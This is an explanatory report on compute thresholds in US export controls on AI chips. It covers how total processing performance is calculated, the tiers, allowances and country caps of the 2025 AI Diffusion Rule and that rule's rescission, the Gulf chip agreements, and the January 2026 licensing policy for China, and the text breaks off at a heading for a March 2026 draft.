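# Compute thresholds in AI governance: caps, licences and notification tiers for buying AI chips

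## What a compute threshold is and how computing power is counted

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power ("compute") at which a legal duty or ban begins. In AI policy, these thresholds often apply to chip sales. Buyers can order freely below the threshold, but once they cross it they must give notice, ask permission or go without. The United States has taken the idea furthest. Its most detailed scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, limited how much computing power individual buyers and whole countries could import. The government never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), but keeps similar rules in force.

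### Chips, clusters and the case for counting them

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first built to draw images for video games. Graphics and AI both require an enormous number of small, similar calculations. An AI model spends most of its time multiplying grids of numbers, and a GPU can do thousands of those multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the dominant maker, adapted its products to this work. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits specialised for multiplying and adding small grids. The first version could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in a single tick of the chip's clock, which comes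 to 64 multiply-and-add steps. Nvidia's H100, from its 2022 generation, has become a common yardstick for computing power.

Training a model means repeatedly feeding it data, scoring its outputs and adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) so that the next outputs score better. A handful of chips could not train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, in any useful time. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which enacted the Diffusion Rule, that the most advanced models need large clusters of advanced chips and that leading developers increase the scale of their biggest models severalfold each year.

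*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges that developers are unlikely ever to be able to avoid data centres by spreading training over many scattered machines, such as home computers, at least for models that are powerful by the standards of their time. Its conclusion about training split between several data centres is much less certain. This second case is the one that would matter to a limit on chip purchases, because a developer could then hold a modest number of chips in each of many places.

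*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why governments can use computing power to govern AI. Large training runs are detectable because they often take thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of electricity. A seller can withhold a physical chip from a customer, but restricting access to data, algorithms or finished models is much harder. Officials can measure computing power and check the figure. Finally, a few companies dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the production of the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, so a government can reach a whole market through a handful of firms.

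Chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated forever. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats the concentration as a temporary opportunity and compares how long it will last with the time needed to develop and spread controls inside chips. It estimates 18 months to four years of research, then another four years of deployment. A rule that works through sales records needs no new hardware and can start sooner, but it also depends on there being few sellers.

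### Three thresholds that look alike

Discussions of AI policy often conflate three kinds of compute threshold. The first applies to the performance of a single chip. Export rules use it to decide which products count as AI chips, a category that includes the H100 but not an ordinary laptop's graphics processor. The second, which this report covers, applies to the total computing power that a buyer or country acquires, calculated by adding up the performance of all the chips in its orders. The third applies to the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites for its reporting requirements, made developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

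A stock of chips is measured by its speed, in operations per second, while a training run is measured by its total number of operations. The two are easy to confuse because both numbers are very large. Dividing the total by the speed gives the time the run would take. A thousand H100s, all running at their theoretical top speed for 8-bit numbers, would take about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ operations, and ten thousand would take just under two months. Real training runs are slower because no developer keeps every chip at its top speed. A ceiling on chips therefore makes a large training run slow but does not forbid it, while a threshold on training applies however long the developer takes.

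### How US law measures a chip

US law expresses a chip's power as its total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) fixed the definition in its rule of October 2023:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip could in theory complete each second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry usually counts each step as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Data sheets usually include the doubling already, so in practice TPP is the advertised number of trillions of operations per second times the bit length. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, but with less precision, and multiplying by the bit length offsets the difference in speed. For example, a chip reaches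 a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits.

The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or roughly 15,800. At 16 bits the speed halves and the bit length doubles, so the score is the same. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together.

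Some AI chips can skip part of the work when enough of the numbers in a grid are zero, and manufacturers' data sheets list a higher speed for these "sparse" grids. The legal definition uses only the speed for dense grids, for which the chip does every multiplication, so using the sparse speed would overstate the chip's computing power.

An order's total TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs. A thousand H100s have a total TPP of about 15.8 million, and dividing any total by 15,800 gives the number of H100-equivalents. TPP doesn't account for memory, which also affects how useful a chip is for AI.

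The legal category that matters most is 3A090.a. It covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced logic silicon. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. A hypothetical data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 and 400 square millimetres of this silicon would have a density of 6.0, which puts it in 3A090.a. With 500 square millimetres, its density would be 4.8, which puts it in 3A090.b, a lesser category with lighter rules. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 fall outside both categories if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres.

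BIS's first version of the category, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Del Sozzo and colleagues recount that Nvidia responded by selling the A800 and H800 in China, near-copies of its A100 and H100 with slower connections. In 2023 BIS removed connection speed from the test. It also added density, because buyers could otherwise combine a larger number of smaller data-centre chips into something equally powerful. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the tightened limits opened a gap in TPP of up to 23.6 times between the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States and the best one outside the controls.

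### How an export licence works

Exporting a chip in category 3A090.a from the United States generally requires a licence, which is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a particular transaction. The application identifies the buyer and the end user, meaning whoever will use the chips. Under the rules in force in August 2026, BIS also required a purchase order and the total TPP, and generally licensed no more than the quantity on the order. Since 2024, BIS has also been able to approve large data-centre operators in advance as validated end users, who can then receive chips without a licence for each shipment.

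A licence exception lets any seller who meets its conditions ship without applying for a licence. In 2023, for example, BIS created one that let sellers send certain less powerful chips to China if they notified the agency first and it raised no objection within 25 days.

Officials reviewing a licence application usually start from a default answer. Under a presumption of approval they grant the application unless they find a reason to refuse, and under a presumption of denial they refuse it unless the applicant makes a persuasive case for approval. Case-by-case review has no default. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, which include China, and a presumption of approval for most buyers in the other countries it brought under control that year. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing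 Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply these items to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the company takes delivery. This has been the law since 17 November 2023. Supplying a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Europe therefore requires a licence, even where supplying a neighbouring European company may not.

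Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, so a law that covered only exports from the United States would miss a large part of the trade. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore need a US licence even if it never enters the United States. The Diffusion Rule expanded this coverage for advanced chips to every destination in the world. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the international law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide coverage in November 2026 but removed most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule.

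### Caps, licence triggers and notification triggers

A quantity rule can take three forms. A notification trigger requires the seller or the buyer to inform the government once purchases pass a set amount, but the sale may then go ahead. A licence trigger requires government approval before a sale past the set amount can go ahead. A cap sets a total that purchases may not exceed.

Suppose a weather-forecasting company wants to buy H100s, and its country is on good but not close terms with Washington. Under a set of invented rules, any order above 3 million TPP requires a notice, and any order that takes the company's purchases for the calendar year above 25 million TPP requires a licence. The country as a whole may hold no more than 600 million TPP of chips imported under licence.

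| Order | TPP of the order | Total that matters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: 100 chips | 1.6 million | Company, this year: 1.6 million | The chips ship with no formality |
| April: 500 chips | 7.9 million | Company, this year: 9.5 million | The seller notifies BIS and ships |
| September: 1,500 chips | 23.7 million | Company, this year: 33.2 million | The seller needs a licence |
| Next March: 5,000 chips | 79.2 million | Country, under licence: 560 million before the order, 639 million after it | The order would break the cap |

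In September the company can improve its chances by explaining what the chips are for and accepting security conditions, then wait for an answer. In March a clean record helps little, because other buyers in the country have already used most of the national ceiling. The company's total also resets to zero each January, while the country's keeps growing until chips wear out or the government raises the ceiling.

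The 25 million TPP that the company may buy each year without a licence is its small-order allowance. The corresponding figure in the 2025 rule was 26.9 million, or about 1,700 H100s. People tend to call this threshold an allowance when describing the purchases permitted below it, and a licence trigger when describing the paperwork required above it. Regulators must also decide which entity counts as the buyer. The 2025 rule counted chips against the allowance of the ultimate consignee, the entity that owns them after export, even if another entity runs the data centre.

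Actual rules are less clear-cut than the example. The 2023 exception for less powerful chips was called a notification, but BIS could object within the 25 days, so it was more like a fast licence. Caps can also be less strict than they sound. In 2025 BIS planned to restrict certain large quantities through a presumption of denial, which would still have let officials approve them.

### From any quantity to large quantities

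In its first years, US policy made little distinction between small and large orders of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages from 7 October 2022, required a licence to export advanced chips to China. The rule of October 2023 extended this requirement to the other arms-embargoed countries and to further places where BIS feared diversion, in which legally exported chips are passed on to buyers who could not lawfully have bought them. The requirement applied to orders of any size because BIS had concluded that military and intelligence services in the countries of concern could use even small quantities. In January 2025, BIS turned to sales in the rest of the world. There it was worried not about a few hundred chips in a company's server room but about clusters big enough to train the most advanced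 models, which could be misused on the spot or become targets for theft and diversion. For most of those countries, it therefore based its rules on quantity, with an exception for amounts well below what such training would take and a licensing policy for anything larger.

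## The tiers of the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It was an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before answering public comments. Sellers had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, and operators of large data centres had until 15 January 2026 to meet some of the security conditions. The next administration stopped enforcement on 13 May 2025, before either deadline.

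### A worldwide licence requirement and three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send a 3A090.a chip, or a computer or circuit board containing one, to any foreign country, to move one between foreign countries, or to hand one to someone else within a foreign country. Previously, whether a licence was needed depended on the destination and on where the customer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security cut the requirement back with licence exceptions, advance approvals and default decisions on applications. Which of these applied to a buyer depended on where it was, where its parent company had its headquarters and how much computing power it wanted.

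The rule sorted countries into three groups, which commentators soon called Tiers 1, 2 and 3. Tier 1 got the easiest terms and consisted of eighteen partners of the United States: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Tier 3 consisted of the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, which kept the strict terms they already had. Every other country fell into Tier 2, and the quantity limits applied mostly to this group.

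The middle tier covered a mix of countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that the tier put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland alongside Yemen. It also included several NATO members, among them Poland, the three Baltic states, Greece and Portugal. The rule loosened controls on buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, who had needed a licence for any AI chip and could now buy modest numbers without one. Polish and Swiss buyers had not needed a licence before, so all of the rule's requirements were new to them.

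The rule also required a licence, with its own exceptions, to export the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. This control is relevant to chip purchases because BIS included conditions about training such models in several of the chip provisions.

### Partner countries and the report at 253 million

Chip sales to the 18 partners were almost unrestricted, though the White House announced that "no restrictions" applied. A buyer in a partner country needed no licence, whatever the size of its order, provided that it and its ultimate parent were both headquartered in a partner country or the United States. But before the first shipment it had to sign a certificate promising not to send the chips to prohibited users or uses, and not to pass them to any company located or headquartered outside the partner countries and the United States. It also had to promise not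 to rent them to such companies for training models above the 10²⁶ threshold. BIS could waive these promises on request.

One certificate covered all later purchases. The seller normally kept it, but had to send it to BIS if the buyer was receiving chips with a cumulative TPP of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100-equivalents. BIS would have learned through this notification threshold who was assembling a large stock of chips in, say, Japan or Germany.

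The headquarters test excluded some data centres in partner countries from the partner exception. For example, a French-owned data centre in France could use the exception, but one owned by an Indian company could not. The Indian company would have had to stay within the small-order allowance, obtain validated status or apply for a licence. In its explanation of the rule, BIS said that licence applications for end users located in partner countries would receive a presumption of approval.

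### Arms-embargoed countries and Notified Advanced Computing

BIS kept its presumption of denial for China, the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau, whether the order was for one H100 or ten thousand. The presumption also covered their companies abroad.

Some chips could still go there through Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), the 2023 licence exception with a 25-day wait for objections. It covered products in the lesser category, 3A090.b, and chips powerful enough for 3A090.a that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as very fast graphics cards for home computers. The H100 could not qualify because it is a data-centre product.

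Sellers already had to give the chip's TPP and performance density in their notice and attach a data sheet showing how the maker designed and marketed the chip. The Diffusion Rule also required them to list every approval the end user had received in the past 12 months, state the chip's memory bandwidth (how fast it can move data in and out of memory) and say whether the chips would go into a computing cluster. If so, they had to give the finished cluster's total TPP and say whether it would serve only a company from the United States or certain allied countries, or would be open to others, for example through a cloud service.

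Officials from BIS and other departments would use the answers to look for military or intelligence ties, among other things. They would also check whether the chip had a TPP above 2,800 or a memory bandwidth above 1,000 gigabytes per second, and how large the data centre was. BIS expected the extra information to speed up reviews and let more notifications through at the first attempt. Reviewers would therefore consider quantity alongside other facts, but the form set no total above which they had to refuse.

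A companion exception called Advanced Computing Authorized let sellers ship the same weaker products anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau without notifying anyone. BIS extended it to the rest of the world in the same rule, because the new worldwide licence requirement would otherwise have applied to home graphics cards shipped to Canada.

### The small-order allowance

The quantity rules for buyers in the middle group had several stages. The lowest was the Low Processing Performance (LPP) exception, which allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence. This is usually given as 1,700 H100s, although at the H100's official score the limit is 1,699 whole chips. Buyers in partner countries could also use the exception but seldom needed it.

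Several conditions came with it:

- The buyer had to certify to the seller that it had not already received 26.9 million TPP under the exception that year. The seller had to email a copy to BIS within 30 days of the shipment.
- The limit counted chips from all sellers together. Buying 1,000 from one supplier and 1,000 from another broke it.
- Chips had to go directly from the exporter to the buyer. Sales through distributors did not qualify, and neither did transfers between companies inside the destination country.
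- For any single shipment reaching 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, the seller had to notify BIS before sending it.
- On receiving the shipment that exhausted its allowance, the buyer had to tell BIS itself.

None of these steps involved a decision by an official. The advance notice for shipments of 3.2 million had no waiting period, unlike Notified Advanced Computing, which had one of 25 days. The notice requirement applied to each shipment separately, so two consignments of 200 chips each would not have triggered it.

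Chips bought this way did not count towards the country cap, as the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in the press release that accompanied the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough for the allowance, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

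BIS gave two definitions of the ultimate consignee, which determined who counted as one buyer. Its explanatory text defined the ultimate consignee as the entity that owns the chips, but the binding text of this exception defined it as "the ultimate parent entity" with ultimate ownership over them. A conglomerate with ten subsidiaries might have argued for ten allowances under the first definition, but had only one to share among them under the second. The binding text would normally prevail. Owners headquartered in partner countries or the United States could also count chips against the allowance of a different company that was going to operate them. An American firm that owned servers run by a Kenyan company could thus have used the Kenyan company's allowance and left its own untouched.

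The certificate had a smaller gap. BIS explained that the buyer must certify both that it was below the limit and that the new order would not take it over, but the model wording in the regulation contained only the first statement. A buyer that had already received 26 million TPP could have signed it truthfully and then ordered another thousand chips, even though that shipment would have broken the annual limit.

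All of this depended on buyers' honesty, at least at the time of sale. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, written by a former lawyer at the chip manufacturer TSMC and a CSIS fellow, asked how BIS would notice a false certificate unless it kept its own running record for each buyer. BIS could have built such a record from the copies emailed to it, but the paper doubted that the agency had the staff to compile and check it.

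### The country cap

A middle-group buyer without special status needed a licence for chips above the allowance. BIS would review applications under a presumption of approval until licensed exports to that country reached 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents. This total covered 2025 to 2027 and did not renew each year, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait for BIS to set a new one. Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards it, and BIS said that chips later lost, broken, moved elsewhere or resold would stop counting.

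Every country in the middle group had the same cap of 790 million TPP, whether it was Malta or India, which has over a billion people and a large software industry.

Once a country reached its cap, BIS would review further applications under a "policy of denial", which is stricter than a presumption of denial. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide by the American law firm Perkins Coie, took this to mean that BIS would deny the applications.

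A government could double its country's cap, to 1.58 billion TPP or about 100,000 H100-equivalents, by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips. The White House described arrangements that would align the country's export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. No country had a raised cap when BIS published the rule. A company that wanted a larger cap could say so in its licence application and name officials in its own government for the United States to contact, but it could not give the assurances itself.

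BIS required a purchase order, which could be conditional on approval, and generally limited the licence to that order. The seller would usually have one year to deliver, whereas most export licences last four years. These conditions discouraged companies from reserving part of the cap for chips they might never buy. BIS also promised to publish how much of each country's cap remained.

The same CSIS paper expected companies to try to reserve a share anyway. A buyer negotiating a large order could not know whether any of the cap would be left when it signed, so it had a reason to apply before the order was quite final. The paper also noted that the rule had no method for dividing the last part of a cap among competing applicants. If 100 million TPP remained and three companies each applied for 60 million in the same week, officials would have had to choose between them or divide the remainder,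 and either decision would have affected competition in that country.

Two clauses in the licensing text also overlapped. The first gave a presumption of approval to any buyer headquartered in a partner country or the United States. The second applied the cap to exports to any middle-group destination. A German company buying chips for a data centre in Poland fell under both. BIS's explanation suggested that the first clause would apply, since it described the cap as a limit on buyers headquartered outside the partner countries, but the regulation itself did not specify which clause took precedence.

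### National validated end users

A company that wanted more chips than the cap allowed had to become a national validated end user. Approval covered one company in one country, up to a ceiling that rose each quarter. Any company could apply if neither it nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country under an arms embargo.

| Period | Ceiling per company per country (TPP) | H100-equivalents |
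|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 million | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 million | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1.266 billion | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1.5825 billion | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1.899 billion | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2.69025 billion | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3.4815 billion | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4.27275 billion | 270,000 |
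| 2027, all year | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

The figures cap the total the company could have installed, not the amount it could add each quarter. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could add 20,000 in the first quarter of 2026. BIS set the ceilings to stay about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

These chips did not count against the country cap, and neither did small orders, so the cap limited only imports under ordinary licences. Several companies in the same country could hold validated end user status. A country with five such companies could in principle have had 1.6 million H100-equivalents by 2027 without using any of its cap.

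In return, the applicant had to meet heavy conditions, which filled 19 numbered paragraphs and also covered its parents and subsidiaries. It could have no ties, including research agreements, with military or intelligence bodies that US export rules single out. It also had to show that it no longer depended on AI chips or advanced networking equipment from companies headquartered in the arms-embargoed countries or Macau. CSIS considered this one of the harder demands, because many middle-group operators had bought Chinese networking equipment for its low cost.

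The data centre had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to vet everyone with unescorted access and turn away people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an arms-embargoed country. The application also had to list current and potential customers and explain how the company could verify that the chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested timing signals between the chips and secure servers nearby, since replies from a chip that has moved a thousand kilometres take measurably longer to arrive.

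An approved company still needed further permission to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold in a middle-group country, even if it had enough chips to do so. Without that permission, it could run such models for users and fine-tune them within limits.

If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed the status. According to CSIS, the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy would review applications. The rule was inconsistent about whether the applicant's government also had to be involved. One passage made an arrangement between that government and Washington a condition of eligibility, while another provided only that Washington "may" seek assurances before approval. A cautious applicant would have assumed that the arrangement was required. BIS could also revoke the status if either government later withdrew from the arrangement.

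### Limits on shares instead of totals

Large cloud companies from the United States and the partner countries had a different route. As universal validated end users they could build data centres anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau on a single approval, under much the same security conditions, with no ceiling in TPP. BIS limited where they put their chips:

- No more than 25% of the company's total computing power could be outside the partner countries and the United States.
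- No more than 7% could be in any one middle-group country.
- A company headquartered in the United States had to keep at least half of its total at home.

The total included all 3A090.a-class chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them, and would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. To use the whole 25%, it would have needed data centres in at least four middle-group countries, because three at 7% make only 21%.

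Unlike a fixed cap, a share limit grows with the company, so each data centre it builds in Texas or Finland lets it build a somewhat bigger one in Brazil. The million-chip company could put 70,000 H100-equivalents into Malaysia, more than Malaysia's whole country cap, but a rival with 100,000 chips could put only 7,000 there. Whether a company exceeds the limit depends on how concentrated its plans are. CSIS singled out the American cloud company Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia and would probably have exceeded 7% there.

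The approval process was lighter than the national one. BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days. Once approved, the company had to give 180 days' notice before the first shipment to a new data centre and 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. It also had to report its holdings twice a year.

Chips held by private manufacturers were not included in any of these counts. A separate exception let companies outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries receive AI chips to develop, make or store them, so that chips passing through server factories in Mexico or Malaysia would not use up the local cap. These companies had to keep records of the chips they received and shipped out, and could not use the chips for training.

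### One company from 150 chips to 60,000

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule from May 2025. Until then, a drug-discovery company in Warsaw with no foreign parent could have bought any number of H100s without a US licence.

In June 2025 the company orders 150 chips, or 2.4 million TPP. It signs the certificate, and the seller ships the chips directly to Warsaw without needing official approval. BIS gets a copy of the certificate within 30 days.

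In September it orders 400 more in one shipment. These add 6.3 million TPP, bringing the year's total to 8.7 million, well inside the allowance. This time the seller must also notify BIS before the chips leave, because the shipment is above 3.2 million TPP, but it still does not have to wait for an answer.

The count returns to zero in January 2026, and the company buys another 1,600 chips in February. Those chips total 25.3 million TPP, so the company can buy 99 more within that year's limit.

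By May the company wants 5,000 chips, or 79.2 million TPP. The seller has to apply to BIS for a licence, attach the purchase order and state the total TPP. If licensed exports to Poland are still well below 790 million TPP, the company can expect approval, and its order will take up a tenth of the national cap. If other Polish buyers have left too little of the cap, BIS will refuse, however harmless the research. The company can then wait for its next annual allowance, hope that the Polish government obtains a higher cap, or rent computing power from someone who already has chips.

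Early in 2027 the company plans a data centre with 60,000 chips. That is about 950 million TPP, more than the entire standard cap. Even if the cap were doubled and none of it had been used, the company would need three-fifths of it and would be unlikely to get that much. It therefore applies to become a national validated end user, and submits its security plans, its customer list, details of its ownership and evidence that it can do without Chinese networking equipment. Officials from the four departments review the application, and the Polish government probably has to reach an arrangement with the US government before they can approve it. Once approved, the company no longer needs a licence for each shipment, and its 60,000 chips are far below its 2027 ceiling of 320,000 H100-equivalents. It must report its inventory and customers twice a year and open its records to inspection.

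The company could avoid most of this by renting capacity from an American cloud provider with universal status, which could build the data centre in Poland if it had room within its 7% limit. The Polish company would then file nothing about the chips, but it would not own them, and the provider would need BIS's permission to let it train a model on them using more than 10²⁶ operations.

### The announcement of May 2025

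On 13 May 2025, two days before sellers had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was abandoning the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. The department said it was rescinding the rule because it would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau promised to issue a regulation formalising the rescission and, later, a replacement rule.

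Despite its title, the press release did not repeal the rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. For a year and a half, exporters had to decide how to treat a law that the responsible agency had promised not to enforce. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies into its own worldwide requirement. Some in the industry wondered whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed along with the new ones, until BIS's 2026 guidance confirmed that it had not.

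Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, about the announcement. GAO's reply in May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, concluded that the press release was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress before it could take effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force and that they should keep checking their transactions against it, because the government has five years to bring a case over a violation. The practical risk was probably small while the same administration stood by its promise, and it lasted until BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster describes how the rescission restored the earlier licence requirements by country group.

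## Thresholds proposed or adopted since the rule was dropped

The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule's country tiers but continued to set numerical thresholds for chips. It first set them in agreements with particular governments and in individual licences. In 2026 it put them back into regulations, first as a ceiling on sales to China and then as a limit on the computing power that data centres can supply to Chinese customers without a licence.

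### Agreements with the Gulf states

Buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have needed a US licence for any AI chip since 2023. The Diffusion Rule would have given them a small-order allowance and a country cap, like buyers in the other middle-group countries. Once BIS stopped enforcing it, their access depended on what their governments could negotiate.

On 13 May 2025, the day BIS announced it was abandoning the rule and while President Trump was in Riyadh, Nvidia announced that Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, would buy 18,000 of its GB300 chips to begin with and several hundred thousand over five years. Two days later the United States and the Emirates announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's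 most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In return, according to the White House, the Emirates would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, and would bring their security rules closer to American ones to prevent diversion.

These agreements are stated in chips rather than TPP, so the figures need converting. According to Nvidia's specifications, each processor in a GB300 system performs about 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000, equivalent to 3.8 H100s. A GB300 module holds two of these processors, and it is seldom clear whether announced figures refer to processors or modules. If they refer to processors, 100,000 GB300s a year for G42 would come to about 380,000 H100-equivalents; if they refer to modules,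 the total doubles. The Diffusion Rule would have let a validated company hold 320,000 H100-equivalents in one country by 2027, after three years of buying.

Chip exports under a government agreement still need export licences, and these came later and in smaller amounts. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips into the Emirates under licences from the Biden administration. In September 2025 it had received licences for the equivalent of another 60,400. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's TPP, so together they equal about 26,000 H100s.

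Later that November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. That is 2.1 billion TPP per company, or about 133,000 H100-equivalents. It was a third more than the Diffusion Rule's ceiling for a validated company at that date, and more than two and a half times its standard cap for a whole country. At least in 2025, the two Gulf companies got more by negotiating than the published limits would have allowed. Companies in countries with less to offer Washington had no comparable figure to plan around.

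### Half of American sales: the January 2026 rule for China

For China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a ceiling that depends on how many chips Americans buy. Its rule of 15 January 2026 moved applications for certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory. The MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at about 20,900. The processors in a GB300 have almost three times the permitted TPP.

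The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This condition stops Nvidia from designing new chips to fit just inside the limits, as it did after 2022.

An applicant must prove, among other things, that the total TPP of the chips exported to China or Macau does not exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same chips shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The US total covers shipments from the chip's launch to the date of the application. BIS's explanatory text compares quantities shipped, while the binding text compares TPP. The two tests give the same answer for a single model, because every unit has the same TPP, but they could differ if one application covered several models.

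If American customers had bought a hypothetical one million H200s, exports to China could reach 500,000, or 7.9 billion TPP. That is ten times the cap the Diffusion Rule would have set for ordinary licensed exports to India or Poland, although officials would still have to approve each licence application for China. The ceiling rises only while Americans keep buying the same model, so it levels off as they move to newer chips. BIS would have to amend the rule before a newer model could replace the old one.

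The exporter must also show that Chinese orders will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. An independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment on American soil. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale.

The policy covers only exports from the United States so, as Pillsbury points out, chips made elsewhere must enter the country before the policy allows them to go to China. That applies to most of Nvidia's chips, which come from Taiwan. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) adds that the United States raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds at about the same time, so the seller may also have to pay import duty.

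The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security and its checks on customers, and confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes. If the buyer will rent the chips out, the application must list the intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia and five other countries. Nobody may give model weights trained on the chips to a user not named in the application unless BIS authorises it. An application missing even one required certification goes back to the presumption of denial.

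BIS kept that presumption for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese company can therefore apply for H200s on better terms for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore. This makes more sense as a way to keep the chips on one supervised route, which the 50% ceiling, the laboratory tests and the import requirement all depend on, than as a way to keep computing power out of China. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year as a result.

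### The draft of March 2026

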